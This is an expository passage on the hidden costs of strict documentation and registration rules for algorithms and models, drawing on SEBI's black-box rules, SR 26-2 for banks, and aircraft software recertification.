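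Paper compliance is a more common danger, and it costs firms money without making anything clearer. SEBI requires a black-box provider to confirm to the exchange that its research report exists, but a report can exist without explaining anything. A bank can likewise produce hundreds of pages on a model without helping a newcomer understand it. Language models make this worse, since they can write a plausible report on any system in minutes. Rules that demand documents were partly effective because writing the documents forced someone to think about the system, and that benefit is lost if nobody has to do so.

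The cost also falls more heavily on small firms. A research analyst's licence costs a large provider little per client, but could put a two-person company out of business. The surviving firms then face less competition, and may have less reason to explain their products to customers. SR 26-2 avoids part of this problem by concentrating on banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it leaves smaller banks largely to their own judgement.

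Strict rules can also delay repairs. Under SEBI's circular, a provider that corrects a fault in a black-box algorithm's logic must register the algorithm again, so it has a reason to leave small faults alone. Aircraft makers must show again that changed software meets its objectives, and may save up minor corrections for a larger release. Delay matters less for an aircraft, whose physics stays the same, than for a trading model in a changing market or a program with a newly discovered security flaw. A regulator can reduce the harm by letting firms make urgent repairs at once and document them afterwards. SR 26-2 similarly lets banks use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, with limits on its use in the meantime.
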